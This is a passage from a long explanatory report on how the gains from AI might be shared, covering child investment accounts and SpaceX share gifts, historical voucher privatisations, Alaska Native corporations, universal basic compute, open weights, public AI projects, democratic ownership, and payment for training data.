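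Holding shares in only one company is risky. SpaceX's share price fell by about 13% between Musk's first promise on October 19 and his larger one on November 25, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America*. Two shares would have been worth about $293 in October. Children who receive the shares in December cannot sell them, even if the price falls further.

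A baby born in 2026 whose parents filled in the forms could start with the $1,000 and two SpaceX shares, worth $1,255 in total. If that grew by 5% a year after inflation, it would be worth about $3,000 after 18 years. A 3% dividend would then pay about $90 a year. A child whose parents also put in the full $5,000 every year would have about $144,000 at the same age.

This is why Mahoney and Shaw (2025), in *The Problem with Trump Accounts*, argue that the scheme mostly benefits well-off Americans. Bethune (2026), in *Will Trump Accounts Close the Racial Wealth Gap, or Worsen It?*, adds that the government cut billions of dollars over the same period from programmes including food aid and Medicaid, which pays for poorer people's health care. For a family that lost either, $90 a year in 2044 would be poor compensation. Still, the gifts so far have gone in equal amounts or to children outside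 the richest areas. The inequality comes mainly from family contributions, which the government could limit without changing the rest of the scheme.

### Who is left out

If the Ohio daughter is 15, she is too old for the $1,000 and for the Dells' gift. She could receive the two SpaceX shares, and perhaps a third from the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, who has pledged shares to children aged 11 to 17 in lower-income areas. Her parents would receive nothing, because the accounts are only for children. The household would gain a one-time $255, or $382 with the third share, compared with about $3,090 a year under the most optimistic reading of the Sanders bill.

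Children, including immigrants, need a valid Social Security number to have an account, and only citizens can receive the $1,000. Babies born from 2029 will get an account but no federal money unless Congress extends the programme. Musk has said he will give every child another share each year, which would help children born later, but neither he nor SpaceX has explained how that would work.

Many children who qualify may also miss out, because SpaceX limited its gift to "currently active" accounts and has not said whether unclaimed accounts count. Fewer than 1% of the 60 million automatic accounts were claimed in their first week (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Trump Says Musk Is Giving SpaceX Stock To Millions Of Kids*). If SpaceX counted only the accounts that families opened themselves, fewer than ten million children would benefit and the gift would be worth less than $2.6 billion.

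Britain's Child Trust Fund, which gave vouchers to children born between 2002 and 2011, also had trouble with unclaimed accounts. In 2024 the British tax authority said that about 670,000 young adults had not claimed accounts that were ready for them, and some did not know they had one. Berggruen and Gardels call the fund a clear success because its 6.3 million accounts held £9 billion by 2023, an average of about £1,430 each, and the government had contributed only £2 billion of that total.

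### What happened in Russia and Czechoslovakia

Even if everyone receives shares, they may not keep them. The largest tests came after communism, when governments gave away much of their countries' industry.

In 1992, Czechoslovakia began letting adult citizens bid for shares in state companies, using books of points that cost about a week's wages. Most people knew little about the companies, and investment funds competed for their points. The best-known fund group, Harvard Capital and Consulting, had no connection with the university. It promised to pay people ten times what their book had cost if they wanted to leave after a year and a day. Investment funds received about 70% of the points in the first round.

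Many Czechs therefore owned shares in a fund, and the fund's managers controlled the companies. The law gave small investors little protection. Some managers sold company assets cheaply to businesses they owned, a practice common enough that Czechs had a name for it, tunnelling. Other investors bought up large stakes, and within a few years control of many companies was concentrated again. A Czech court later tried the founder of the Harvard funds in his absence and convicted him of fraud.

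Russia started giving out vouchers in October 1992, to children as well as adults. Each had a face value of 10,000 roubles, and people could use it to bid for shares, put it into a fund or sell it for cash. Prices rose by more than 2,000% that year, and many families who needed money at once sold their vouchers for the equivalent of a few dollars. Others put their vouchers into funds that later collapsed.

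Workers and managers also had the right to buy shares in their own companies on favourable terms, and surveys in the mid-1990s found that these insiders held more than half of the average privatised firm. Managers then bought shares from their workers, sometimes pressuring them to sell. In *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000), the legal scholars Bernard Black, Reinier Kraakman and Anna Tarassova described how those in control also diverted companies' profits to themselves, so that a small shareholder who refused to sell could still end up with nothing.

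Vouchers explain only part of Russia's inequality. Some of the largest fortunes came from a separate programme in 1995, in which the state handed its stakes in oil and metals companies to a few bankers at very low prices. Americans would also have better information, because SpaceX has to publish its accounts and anyone can look up the price of a share before selling it. They would be much less likely to sell for a fraction of the market price, but could still need the money urgently.

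A ban on sales would have helped the Russian families who sold their vouchers for a few dollars, but not the Czechs whose fund managers had stripped the companies of their assets. Those Czechs needed courts and regulators that protected small shareholders.

### Shares that stay in the family

Congress tried the opposite rule in Alaska in 1971, when it settled the land claims of the state's Indigenous peoples by giving about 44 million acres and $962.5 million to new corporations that they would own. Each eligible person alive on December 18, 1971 typically received 100 shares in a regional corporation, and most also received shares in a village corporation.

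Shareholders could not sell their shares for 20 years. As the ban neared its end, many feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and, with them, the land. At the request of Alaska Native leaders, Congress changed the law in 1988 so that the ban would continue unless a corporation's shareholders voted to end it. No regional corporation is known to have ended it. People can leave their shares to heirs or give them to close relatives, but a non-Native heir usually cannot vote with them.

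More than 50 years later, ownership is still spread among Alaska Native families. But children born after the 1971 date received no shares of their own. If a woman left her 100 shares equally to four children, and each of them did the same, every grandchild would have 6¼. Some corporations have voted to issue new shares to younger people. This makes each existing share worth less, so the older generation has to agree to give up part of its income.

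The ban also ties people to one company's fortunes. A few corporations have oil or valuable minerals and have paid large dividends, while others have paid little. One regional corporation, Bering Straits, went through bankruptcy in the 1980s, and its shareholders could not have sold their shares beforehand. Congress foresaw part of this problem and required each regional corporation to share 70% of its timber and mineral income among all the regional corporations, in proportion to how many people each has enrolled. Shareholders in a region without oil therefore receive some of the oil money, even though they cannot buy shares elsewhere.

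### Should people be allowed to sell?

The main schemes answer this question differently.

| Scheme | Can people sell? | What later generations receive |
|---|---|---|
| Roemer's coupons | Only in exchange for other shares | Coupons on reaching adulthood |
| Altman's 2021 plan | Yes, but not their future grants | Yearly grants from age 18 |
| Trump Accounts | Families cannot take money out until the child is about 18 | An account, with $1,000 only for citizens born 2025–2028 |
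| Russian vouchers | Yes, immediately | Only what they inherit |
| Alaska Native corporations | Only if shareholders vote to allow it | Inherited shares, and new ones in some corporations |

If people can sell their shares, ownership may not stay widespread for long. Suppose a country gives its poorer citizens half of all company shares, and each year they sell 5% of their remaining shares to richer people. After 20 years they would hold about 18% of all shares. Growiec and colleagues therefore want to ban transfers, and they would also stop people from building up larger holdings.

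But a ban can be expensive for the people it protects. Suppose the bookkeeper has $10,000 of shares that return 7% a year and a $10,000 debt on which she pays 20%. If she could sell the shares and clear the debt, she would be $1,300 a year better off. She might also want to retrain, move to another city or start a business. Property is supposed to make such choices possible, but under the ban she could not use her capital for any of them.

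A ban on selling shares is also hard to enforce, because a lender might offer a shareholder cash now in return for the next 20 years of dividends. Altman anticipated this in a 2021 essay and proposed that courts refuse to enforce any deal in which people sold or borrowed against their future payments. That rule would protect shareholders from bad deals, but it would also stop them from using the payments to get a mortgage.

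Roemer's rule avoids part of the dilemma. If people can swap shares for other shares but not for cash, they can spread their risks without the rich buying them out. Under that rule, an Alaska Native shareholder could have exchanged Bering Straits shares for others before the company failed. The bookkeeper still could not pay off her debt, however, and companies would need another way to raise money, because savers could no longer buy new shares from them. Roemer wanted the state and public banks to provide the money, which would give officials considerable influence over investment.

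Regular grants are another solution, because they replace the shares people sell. If companies handed over 2.5% of their shares every year, as Altman suggested, and people still sold 5% of their holdings every year, the public's stake in the companies would settle at about a third instead of shrinking towards zero. Someone who sold too cheaply at 20 would get more shares at 21. Other investors would bear the cost of this tax for as long as the scheme lasted.

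If the government banned all sales and put everyone's money in the same broad fund, the bookkeeper would have a right to the income but no useful vote. Each year she would receive the same amount as from a social dividend paid by that fund. The account would be in her name, which might make it harder for politicians to take away, but they could still change the rules, as Congress did in Alaska in 1988.

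## Could computing power or model weights be shared out directly?

A share in an AI company entitles its owner to some of the profits but not to use of the company's chips. On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, Sam Altman suggested giving people computing time directly. He wondered whether the future might look more like universal basic compute than universal basic income, with everybody getting "a slice of GPT-7's compute", according to the transcript in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*. He was using GPT-7 to mean some future OpenAI model. People could use their slice, resell it or donate it to somebody doing cancer research.

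TechSpot noted that Altman gave no further detail. By July 2025 he was talking about free allowances of tokens, according to TBPN Digest's *Sam Altman on Theo Von* (2025).

### What would people have a claim on?

The claim could be on particular chips, hours of computing, a model's output or a share of all capacity. Some of these would hold their value much better than others.

| Claim on | What the holder could do | What happens over time |
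|---|---|---|
| A particular chip | Run any model, or rent the chip out | The chip ages and eventually earns less than its electricity costs |
| A fixed number of hours on a standard chip | Run any model | The amount of computing stays the same, but its price can rise or fall |
| A fixed number of tokens | Get output from a named model | Better models soon make the old one's output cheap |
| A fixed share of total capacity | Run any model | The slice grows with the industry, as long as somebody pays for new chips |

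Chips can lose value even when demand for computing is high. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) shows that the typical rent for chips from before 2020 fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, while the typical rent for the newest generation rose from $2.12 to $5.45. A family with a claim on the older chips would have lost 40% of its hourly rental income.

A token allowance would also need frequent revision. A large model can use many times as much computing power per token as a small one, so the rules would have to specify a model and when a newer one would replace it.

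OpenAI could not simply hand out chips, because it rents nearly all the compute it uses. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. People given a slice of compute would depend on a cloud company to keep the hardware running and on OpenAI to let them run its weights. They would have a right to a service, which they could use or sell, although Altman said they would own part of the productivity.

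### What would a slice be worth?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Running all year, they would supply about 15.3 billion hours of computing. If OpenAI shared this equally among 340 million Americans, each would get the use of one chip for about 45 hours a year.

Businesses were paying $2.74 an hour to rent an H100 in mid-October 2026, below the typical advertised price of $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At $2.74, the slice would be worth about $123 a year, or $369 for the Ohio household. The table compares this with some other ways of dividing compute. Its worldwide figure of 16 million H100-equivalents comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

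| Compute shared out | Among | Hours each per year | Value each at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of what OpenAI was using | 340 million Americans | 4.5 | $12 |
| Everything OpenAI was using | 340 million Americans | 45 | $123 |
| All AI compute running worldwide | 340 million Americans | 412 | $1,130 |
| All AI compute running worldwide | 8.2 billion people | 17 | $47 |

Only the first row is at all realistic, since the second would leave OpenAI with nothing for research or paying customers. The figures are for the end of 2025. Epoch AI expected the world's compute to grow two- to threefold during 2026 and OpenAI's about fourfold, so the same proportions would now amount to more compute.

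The slices would cost money, because the rent has to cover electricity, buildings and replacement chips. Renting as much compute as OpenAI was using would cost the government about $42 billion a year, or more if such a large order pushed up the price. The government could pay from general taxation, or collect computing hours or money from operators through a compute tax or permits, which a later section covers.

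Many people already have something like a small share of computing power. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve around a billion users. At the year-end rate, that comes to about 7.6 hours of computing time per user per year, worth $21. But users cannot sell this time, and OpenAI can reduce it whenever it likes.

### Why not give people the money?

If the bookkeeper can sell her 45 hours for $123, and anyone with $123 can buy 45 hours, the slice leaves her about as well off as a cash payment of $123. The main difference is that the slice's value rises and falls with the price of compute. She might also get slightly less than the market price, because a broker would charge a fee to bundle thousands of tiny slices for a business.

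A government could pay people the value of their slices in cash, so they wouldn't need to use the chips themselves. In August 2026 CME Group (2026), which runs exchanges for commodities such as oil, announced futures contracts that would each represent a month's rent for one Nvidia chip. The contracts would settle in cash and were due to start trading on 5 October, according to The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October*. Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that they missed that date because the American regulator had not approved them. But the price indexes behind the contracts already exist, and a government could use one to set a yearly payment.

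That payment would be unpredictable. One index of H100 rents fell from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025, according to *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025). The Ohio household's payment for its three slices would have fallen from $412 a year to $318. In 2026 rents rose by 40%, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

Over a longer period, the price of computing will probably fall. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If rents fell to match, the $123 slice would be worth about $33 after five years. People who used their hours could still do as much computing as before, probably with better models, but those who relied on selling them would lose nearly three-quarters of that income.

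Cheaper compute could also reduce the wages of people whose whole job AI can do. If the compute needed to prepare a set of accounts fell from $2 to $1, a bookkeeper could charge only half as much for her own work, and the cash value of her share of compute would also halve. Some of the things she buys would get cheaper, but her mortgage would not, so a payment in dollars would protect her better.

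A claim on compute is more useful if compute becomes expensive or hard to get. Early in November 2026, Sarı found that providers marked only 30% of their listings for the H100 chip as available, and 15% of those for the newer B200. The figures cover listings, not actual stocks, but they suggest that buyers cannot always get computing time at short notice, even if they can pay for it. In a severe shortage, a guaranteed allowance would reserve some computing time for each holder, as rationing does.

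The allowance could also make people less dependent on AI companies if the law let recipients use it to run any lawful program on any suitable hardware. A slice that worked only with GPT-7 would make them more dependent on OpenAI, which could change the model or its terms of service. If people could not resell their slices, the scheme would mostly guarantee customers for OpenAI.

### Would publishing the weights be a way of sharing them?

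If people had computing time, they would still need a model to run on it. Open weights would let them run one without anyone's permission. They could also modify the model, which customers of a closed service can usually do only in ways the developer allows.

Open weights do not pay anyone a dividend, and they can reduce the profits that would fund one. Suppose that in a country of 100 people, 50 each spend $200 a year on a closed AI service and the other 50 do not use it. Each user costs the developer $80 a year to serve, so the developer makes $6,000 in annual profit. If a public fund owns half of the developer, and the developer pays out all its profit, everyone in the country receives $30 a year.

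Now suppose somebody publishes an equally good model and competition pushes the price down to $80. Each user saves $120 but loses the $30 dividend, for a net gain of $90. Non-users lose $30 each. Publishing weights therefore helps people in proportion to how much AI they use, directly or through cheaper goods, whereas a social dividend gives everyone the same amount.

Some of the savings may go to hardware owners instead, because people still need chips to run free weights. SemiAnalysis listed the popularity of open models such as Kimi K2.5 among the reasons that H100 rental prices rose in 2026.

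Open models are now close enough to the best closed ones to compete with them. In May 2026 Epoch AI described open-weight models, such as those from China's DeepSeek, as not far behind in quality. It estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

If the gap stays this small, closed developers will have less than a year after each release to charge for abilities that nobody offers free. But the public has no right to the next open model. DeepSeek publishes its weights by choice and could stop if its owners wanted more income.

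Publishing a model's weights also cannot be undone, whereas Congress can change a dividend and a company can withdraw a service. This matters because a model that can do accounting may also be able to help someone break into computer systems, and more capable models could help people make weapons. A company that runs its own model can look for such uses and close the accounts of those responsible. If the weights are public, users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer has no reliable way to notice or stop them.

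Supporters of open weights reply that publishing them lets outsiders study a model's faults and prevents a few companies from controlling a technology that everyone needs. Both arguments have merit, and how much each matters depends on what a particular model can do. As a compromise, developers could wait, say, a year before publishing a model's weights. That would give people time to fix many of the weaknesses the model could exploit, but the public would always be using models about a year behind the best closed ones.

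### Public computers and public models

Governments could provide computing power and models themselves instead of waiting for companies to share. An essay in the newsletter onepercentrule proposes publicly owned compute, data and models, under a body like a utility or the BBC. It compares this with the Rural Electrification Administration, which in the 1930s brought power to parts of rural America that private companies had left without electricity. The essay gives no budget. Some governments have started on parts of the plan, mostly on a small scale.

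| Project | Public money | What it provides | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain | £225 million | 5,448 Nvidia chips, since July 2025 | Mainly researchers, who have to apply |
| Apertus, Switzerland | 20 million francs over four years, for the wider research programme | An open model, published in September 2025 | Anyone with enough compute |
| IndiaAI Mission | About $1.2 billion over five years from 2024, for the whole programme | Chips at a subsidised price of about 65 rupees (less than $1) an hour | Mainly start-ups, researchers and students |
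| AI gigafactories, European Union | A €20 billion fund, announced in February 2025 | Plans for up to five centres with about 100,000 chips each | Companies and researchers, once the centres open |

At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using roughly 320 times as much compute as Isambard-AI has. If Britain shared Isambard-AI equally among its 69 million residents, each would get about 40 minutes a year on one of its GPUs, worth less than $2. Research centres like this help scientists who could not afford commercial prices, but they are far too small to give everyone a useful allowance.

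Training a public model that matches the best commercial ones would be expensive too. The Swiss model, Apertus, was well behind the leading models when it came out. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, according to media reports cited by Epoch AI. About half of that compute went to research and training, and that half cost several hundred times the Swiss programme's four-year budget. The Swiss did publish the code for Apertus and document its training data, which few companies do, so outsiders can check how the team built it.

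A government could avoid most of that cost by running open weights that others had trained. If the bookkeeper needed an AI agent to prepare accounts, a public service could charge her the $2 the compute cost, even if private suppliers charged $7. Furendal discusses such a "public option", an AI service that the government provides to everyone at a reasonable fixed price. This service would give the Ohio household an alternative if a private company cut them off or raised its prices. It would work only as long as somebody kept publishing good models, and the government would have to make sure they were safe.

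Other governments have negotiated with AI companies for access to commercial services. Estonia's AI Leap programme began in September 2025 with about 20,000 upper-secondary pupils and their teachers. In May 2025 OpenAI said that the United Arab Emirates would be the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide. The company had not said that every resident would get a paid subscription for free, although some reports did. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Altman and the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had discussed giving ChatGPT Plus to everyone in Britain. The idea could have cost up to £2 billion, or about £29 per resident, but it made little progress.

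Such deals can get people a large discount and reach the public much sooner than a new data centre would. But residents would only have a subscription they couldn't sell, and they would lose it when the contract ended. By then schools and offices might depend on the service, which would make it easier for the company to raise the price.

### Should democracy extend to AI companies?

None of these arrangements gives the public much control over what the leading companies build. Furendal makes two arguments based on democracy for collective ownership, which could range from a public fund with seats on company boards to nationalisation.

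One argument begins with the fact that a few executives and engineers decide what kinds of AI to develop. Voters can influence them indirectly by electing politicians who regulate the industry, and the companies may also happen to want what the public wants. Furendal thinks this is not enough, because the public never authorised the executives and engineers to make such important decisions. He draws on the political theorist Robert Dahl, who argued that if democracy is justified in governing a state, it must also be justified in governing a business.

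Dahl's comparison works best for employees, because a company gives them orders much as a state does its citizens. Anthropic doesn't give the Ohio driver orders. He might lose his job because of its decisions, but a new supermarket might also put a corner shop out of business, and few people think this gives the shopkeeper a vote on the supermarket's board. The argument therefore needs a reason to treat AI differently, and the best one is that AI's effects could be much larger and harder to escape. That would clearly be true under full automation but is less clear today.

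Furendal's other argument is that rich AI companies could weaken democratic institutions. They can lobby for laws that suit them, and they can influence governments even without lobbying, because politicians know that investment may go elsewhere if they raise taxes or tighten rules. A basic income would leave this power intact. Regulation might not be enough either, since the companies could become powerful enough to undermine it. Furendal finds the case for collective ownership most compelling when it is based on this danger, because ownership would give the public's representatives a part in the companies' decisions.

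A company strong enough to defeat a regulation could probably also defeat a bill to take its shares. Public ownership is a better safeguard than regulation only if the public acquires the shares before companies become that powerful, and if later governments would find it harder to give up the shares than to repeal a regulation. This is a reason to act early, while it is still uncertain how powerful the companies will become.

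Public ownership could also concentrate power in the state. Furendal acknowledges that a small political elite could abuse collective ownership in a country without democratic control. Even in a democracy, a government that owned all the leading models would add economic power to its control over the police and the army. A public option alongside private companies carries less of this risk than nationalisation, but it gives voters less control.

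Critics also say that collective ownership would slow innovation. Furendal answers that private research has always relied on publicly funded science, and that many engineers care about more than pay. He argues that a public project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could compete with companies in both money and prestige.

That was more plausible when he wrote in 2024. Apollo cost about $260 billion in 2020 prices, or roughly $20 billion a year, while OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. According to Epoch AI, total investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year. A public project could still do valuable research for $20 billion, but it probably wouldn't overtake the leading companies unless it found much cheaper methods.

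Furendal also questions whether AI ought to develop as fast as possible. Several companies now spend enormous sums on models with similar abilities. Voters might prefer to use some of that money and energy for other things, or they might want AI to develop faster. Furendal thinks the pace should be a democratic decision. A single country could set the pace for its own companies but not for their foreign competitors.

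It also matters who the owners are. Furendal notes that if AI engineers owned their companies as cooperatives, workers displaced by AI would gain nothing. If the United States nationalised its AI companies, American voters might gain some control over them, but most people whose work AI could affect live in other countries and would have no vote.

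## Could people be paid for the data that AI learns from?

Hundreds of millions of people helped to make AI models by creating the training data, usually without knowing it, and the models would be nearly useless without that data. They may therefore have a claim to part of what the models earn, even if they own no shares in AI companies and have no vote over them. Sanders justifies his levy in a similar way, by appealing to humanity's collective knowledge.

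### What might contributors be owed?

Suppose the Ohio bookkeeper spent years answering strangers' questions on an accounting forum. An AI company copies the forum to train its model, and some of her clients then switch to the model. She could argue that the model can do accounts partly because of her work, and that anyone who contributes to a profit should share in it.

The company could reply that she published her answers for anyone to read. An apprentice who learned from them and then competed with her would have owed her nothing. But a model can serve every client at once, not just the few an apprentice could. Furendal adds that many people accepted websites' terms long before anyone talked about training data, so they could not have known what they were giving away.

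The company could also say that it took nothing from her, because her answers are still on the forum. Furendal likens a company in this position to a hydroelectric plant that sells power while the river still flows for everyone else. He answers that the first AI companies got an unusually good bargain, because they copied the internet when it was full of human writing. Their products now fill it with machine-made text and take income from the journalists who would have written more.

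The objection that the model would be just as good without her is harder to answer. Furendal accepts that data about any one person is practically worthless until someone combines it with data about many others. He notes that most people who use services to sell their own data can earn only $5 to $15 a month. A few artists are exceptions. Greg Rutkowski's fantasy pictures, which he had posted with detailed descriptions, had an outsized influence on some image generators, so a licence fee for him would make sense. For everyone else, Furendal would treat data as a commons whose value belongs to the public.

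That gives up the link between payment and authorship, which distinguishes this claim from the case for a basic income. Payment by contribution would give a retired blogger with a good pension more than a nurse who never posted anything, and a newborn baby would get nothing. Payment by need would favour the poorest of the three, and payment by citizenship would treat them all alike. However, contribution does not depend on where people live, so a programmer in Nairobi who answered questions online has as good a claim as one in Ohio who did the same.

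An article in Lawfare rejects all of this as the wrong test, arguing that society should pay authors only if doing so leads to more ideas in the long run, because ideas do the most good when everyone can use them freely. On that view, the bookkeeper should be paid nothing for her old answers because she has already written them, though payment for new work might still be worthwhile.

### Paying individuals for data as labour

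Supporters of treating data as labour want developers to pay the people who produce it, much as a newspaper pays a freelance writer. This would require some way to set the price.

One way to value training data is to estimate what it would cost to pay people to write it from scratch. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) did this for 64 language models. It assumed that people would type 30 words a minute without stopping to think, for $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a 70,000-word novel would cost $150. Even so, the text for each model would cost at least ten times as much as training the model, and 300 times as much for OpenAI's GPT-4.

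These figures show how much human effort went into the text, but no developer would pay that much for a copy. A good dictionary would cost millions of dollars to write from scratch, but a copy sells for $20.

How much a developer will pay for an item depends on how much it improves the model. The developer could measure this by retraining the model without the item, but that test fails when people's work overlaps. Suppose Ana and Ben have each written an equally good guide to bookkeeping, and Chloe has written exercises that are useless without a guide. A model trained on either guide earns $60. Adding the other guide earns nothing more, while adding the exercises brings the total to $90. If Ana's guide were removed, the model would still earn $90, so by this test she is owed nothing. The same is true of Ben, even though the model would earn nothing if both guides were removed.

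The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution to this problem in 1953. If the three people hand in their work one at a time, each can be paid the value their work adds to what has already been handed in. A person's Shapley value is the average of these payments over every possible order.

| Order | Ana adds | Ben adds | Chloe adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Chloe | $60 | $0 | $30 |
| Ana, Chloe, Ben | $60 | $0 | $30 |
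| Ben, Ana, Chloe | $0 | $60 | $30 |
| Ben, Chloe, Ana | $0 | $60 | $30 |
| Chloe, Ana, Ben | $90 | $0 | $0 |
| Chloe, Ben, Ana | $0 | $90 | $0 |
| **Average** | **$35** | **$35** | **$20** |

The payments add up to the full $90. For *n* contributors, person *i* receives:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is any group that leaves out person *i*, |S| is the number of people in it, and v(S) is what a model would earn with only that group's work. The sum covers all such groups. The fraction is the proportion of possible orders in which exactly that group comes before person *i*.

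The method is fair to people whose work overlaps, but it pays each of them very little when there are many. If a thousand people had written equally good guides, each would receive about 6 cents, while Chloe would receive almost $30.

It is also expensive, because the developer has to find out what a model trained on each possible group's data would earn. Three contributors make seven possible groups, and 30 make more than a billion. Researchers can sample some of the orders in which contributors could be added, or estimate an item's influence without retraining, but for billions of web pages even these shortcuts could cost more than the payments.

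Weyl and Castro Fernandez, in *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need*, propose to price categories of data using records that developers already keep. Developers measure how much a model improves with more data or more compute, and from these "scaling laws" they could estimate how much of its value comes from data. They also choose what proportion of the training text to take from each kind of source. If a model were worth $1 billion, data accounted for 40% of that and journalism made up 5% of the training text, journalists and their publishers would be due $20 million.

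This would take far less computation than calculating Shapley values. But the mixture partly reflects how much of each kind of text exists, so it is only a rough guide to quality. And if payments depended on the mixture, developers would have a reason to use less of the data they had to pay for.

Even a generous fund would produce small payments. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was equivalent to about $32.6 billion a year. If the company paid a tenth of that to the people who wrote ten trillion words of training text, in proportion to length, the 70,000-word novel would earn its author about $23 a year, and the bookkeeper would receive about $3.26 a year for fifty forum answers of 200 words each.

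She might not even receive that. Deals for training data can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025), but most of the money goes to whoever owns the collection. In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) examined 73 public deals and found that the documented royalties for creators rounded to zero. Web pages also rarely identify their authors in a form that software can read, as Kandpal and Raffel point out, let alone include payment details.

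### Could payment make creators easier to replace?

A royalty can raise creators' incomes but also cause them to lose customers. In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) modelled a website that sells creators' work alongside AI-generated alternatives, as some photography sites do. The AI learns from the creators' work, and creators who leave take their data with them.

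Suppose a photographer will stay on the site only if she earns at least $1,000 a year from it. If the site pays nothing for training data, it has to keep her photographs cheap enough to sell, or she will leave and its AI will get worse. If the site has to share its AI revenue, it can pay her $1,200 for her data and raise the price of her photographs until nobody buys them. She earns more, but only by supplying data to the AI that replaced her photographs. In the model, this happens to the lower-quality creator, even though the AI is no better or cheaper than before. Customers are worse off because the site charges more for creators' work.

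The photographer has this bargaining power only because the site needs her permission to keep using her pictures. If a developer has already copied the bookkeeper's answers and can keep them, she has no such power, and a royalty would just be extra money for her.

### What Anthropic paid for pirated books

Authors have obtained one large payment from an AI company, though not for training itself. The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. According to a ruling in the case, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, the company had built a permanent central library from pirated and purchased books and trained models on selections from it.

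Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on copyrighted books was legal but downloading them from pirate websites was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' remaining claim, which concerned the downloads. Another judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026, rejecting arguments that the sum was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

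AP (2026) reported that the settlement covers more than 482,000 books and that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them by July. The settlement comes to about $3,100 a book before costs. Lawyers' fees of $101 million (Law360, *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*) take about $210 of that. In November, The Authors Guild told claimants to expect about 70% of their money in the first payments, due later that month, because Anthropic had not yet paid everything it owed (*Important Anthropic Settlement Update*, 2026).

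At $23 a year, the novelist in the earlier example would need about 130 years to earn $3,000. The settlement paid so much more because it reflected what a jury might have awarded. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately infringes, or about $72 billion for 482,000 books.

The settlement is therefore weak evidence of what a book is worth as training data. If training on lawfully acquired books is legal, a developer can buy a second-hand copy for $10, scan it and owe the author nothing. Other courts may disagree with Alsup, which would put authors in a much stronger position. For now, the bookkeeper has no similar claim, because she published her answers on an open website, so nobody had to pirate them.

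### Taxing what companies cannot account for

A government could avoid the problem of valuing each person's work by taxing AI companies and giving everyone the same amount. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised the idea of a "data dividend" in 2019. In a 2021 report, the computer scientist Nicholas Vincent and his co-authors suggested taxing companies according to how many users they had, as a rough measure of how much they relied on other people's data.

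Under the proposal in Vincent (2026), the government would assume that a company's capable, profitable model owes part of its value to data that belongs to everyone, and tax that part. The company could lower its bill by showing that it had obtained its data fairly, for example by licensing it. To do so, it would have to list its sources, prove how it got the data and run experiments to show how much each source mattered. Independent auditors would check the evidence.

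Vincent gives the example of a system that earns $10 billion a year in rent. If the government assumed that half came from common data, $5 billion would be taxable. If the company could show that it had licensed half of the data behind the model's abilities, the taxable amount would fall to $2.5 billion. Even if the government took all of that and shared it equally, each of 340 million Americans would receive only about $7.

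Besides equal cheques, Vincent would consider spending the money on public goods or putting it into a national or, ideally, a global fund, as long as nobody tried to work out what each person was owed. Equal payments would meet that condition, and the nurse and the baby would receive them too.

The 50% is a placeholder, and Vincent acknowledges that a model's abilities also come from compute, algorithms and design. A company with unusually good engineers might therefore be taxed for value that its engineers, not the public, created. Under the discount for licensed data, a developer that bought a forum's archive from the company that ran it would also pay less tax, even if the people who wrote the answers got nothing. Vincent wants the discount to reward healthy data markets in which creators have collective bargaining power, so the auditors would need to check both that the developer paid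 a licence fee and who received it.

### A public trust for the internet

A tax collects money after a company has used the data. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) proposed in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* that the public should control access to the data from the start. A public data trust would collect the contents of the internet and license them to commercial developers for a percentage of their models' revenue.

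If the trust charged 10% and Anthropic were its only customer, it would receive about $3.3 billion a year at the company's 2026 pace. That would pay each American about $9.60, or $29 to the Ohio household. Split among the world's roughly six billion internet users, it would be about 54 cents each. More customers would increase these payments, but they would still be far too small to live on.

Unlike the other designs, the trust could refuse to license data. It could withhold new data from a developer that ignored safety rules, or require each licensee to offer a cheap public service. Citizens would then have some say over how companies use what they wrote.

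This depends on developers having no other source of data, but they can already copy the internet, and the largest have done so. Chan and colleagues therefore propose combining regulation, positive incentives and ways of checking what a model has learned from. The trust might, for instance, offer cleaner data than a developer could easily collect. It would also need a law allowing it to license work whose copyright belongs to someone else. Many novelists would oppose such a law if the income went to the public. A developer in a country outside the scheme could still train on the same pages without paying.

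### Owning a share of the model

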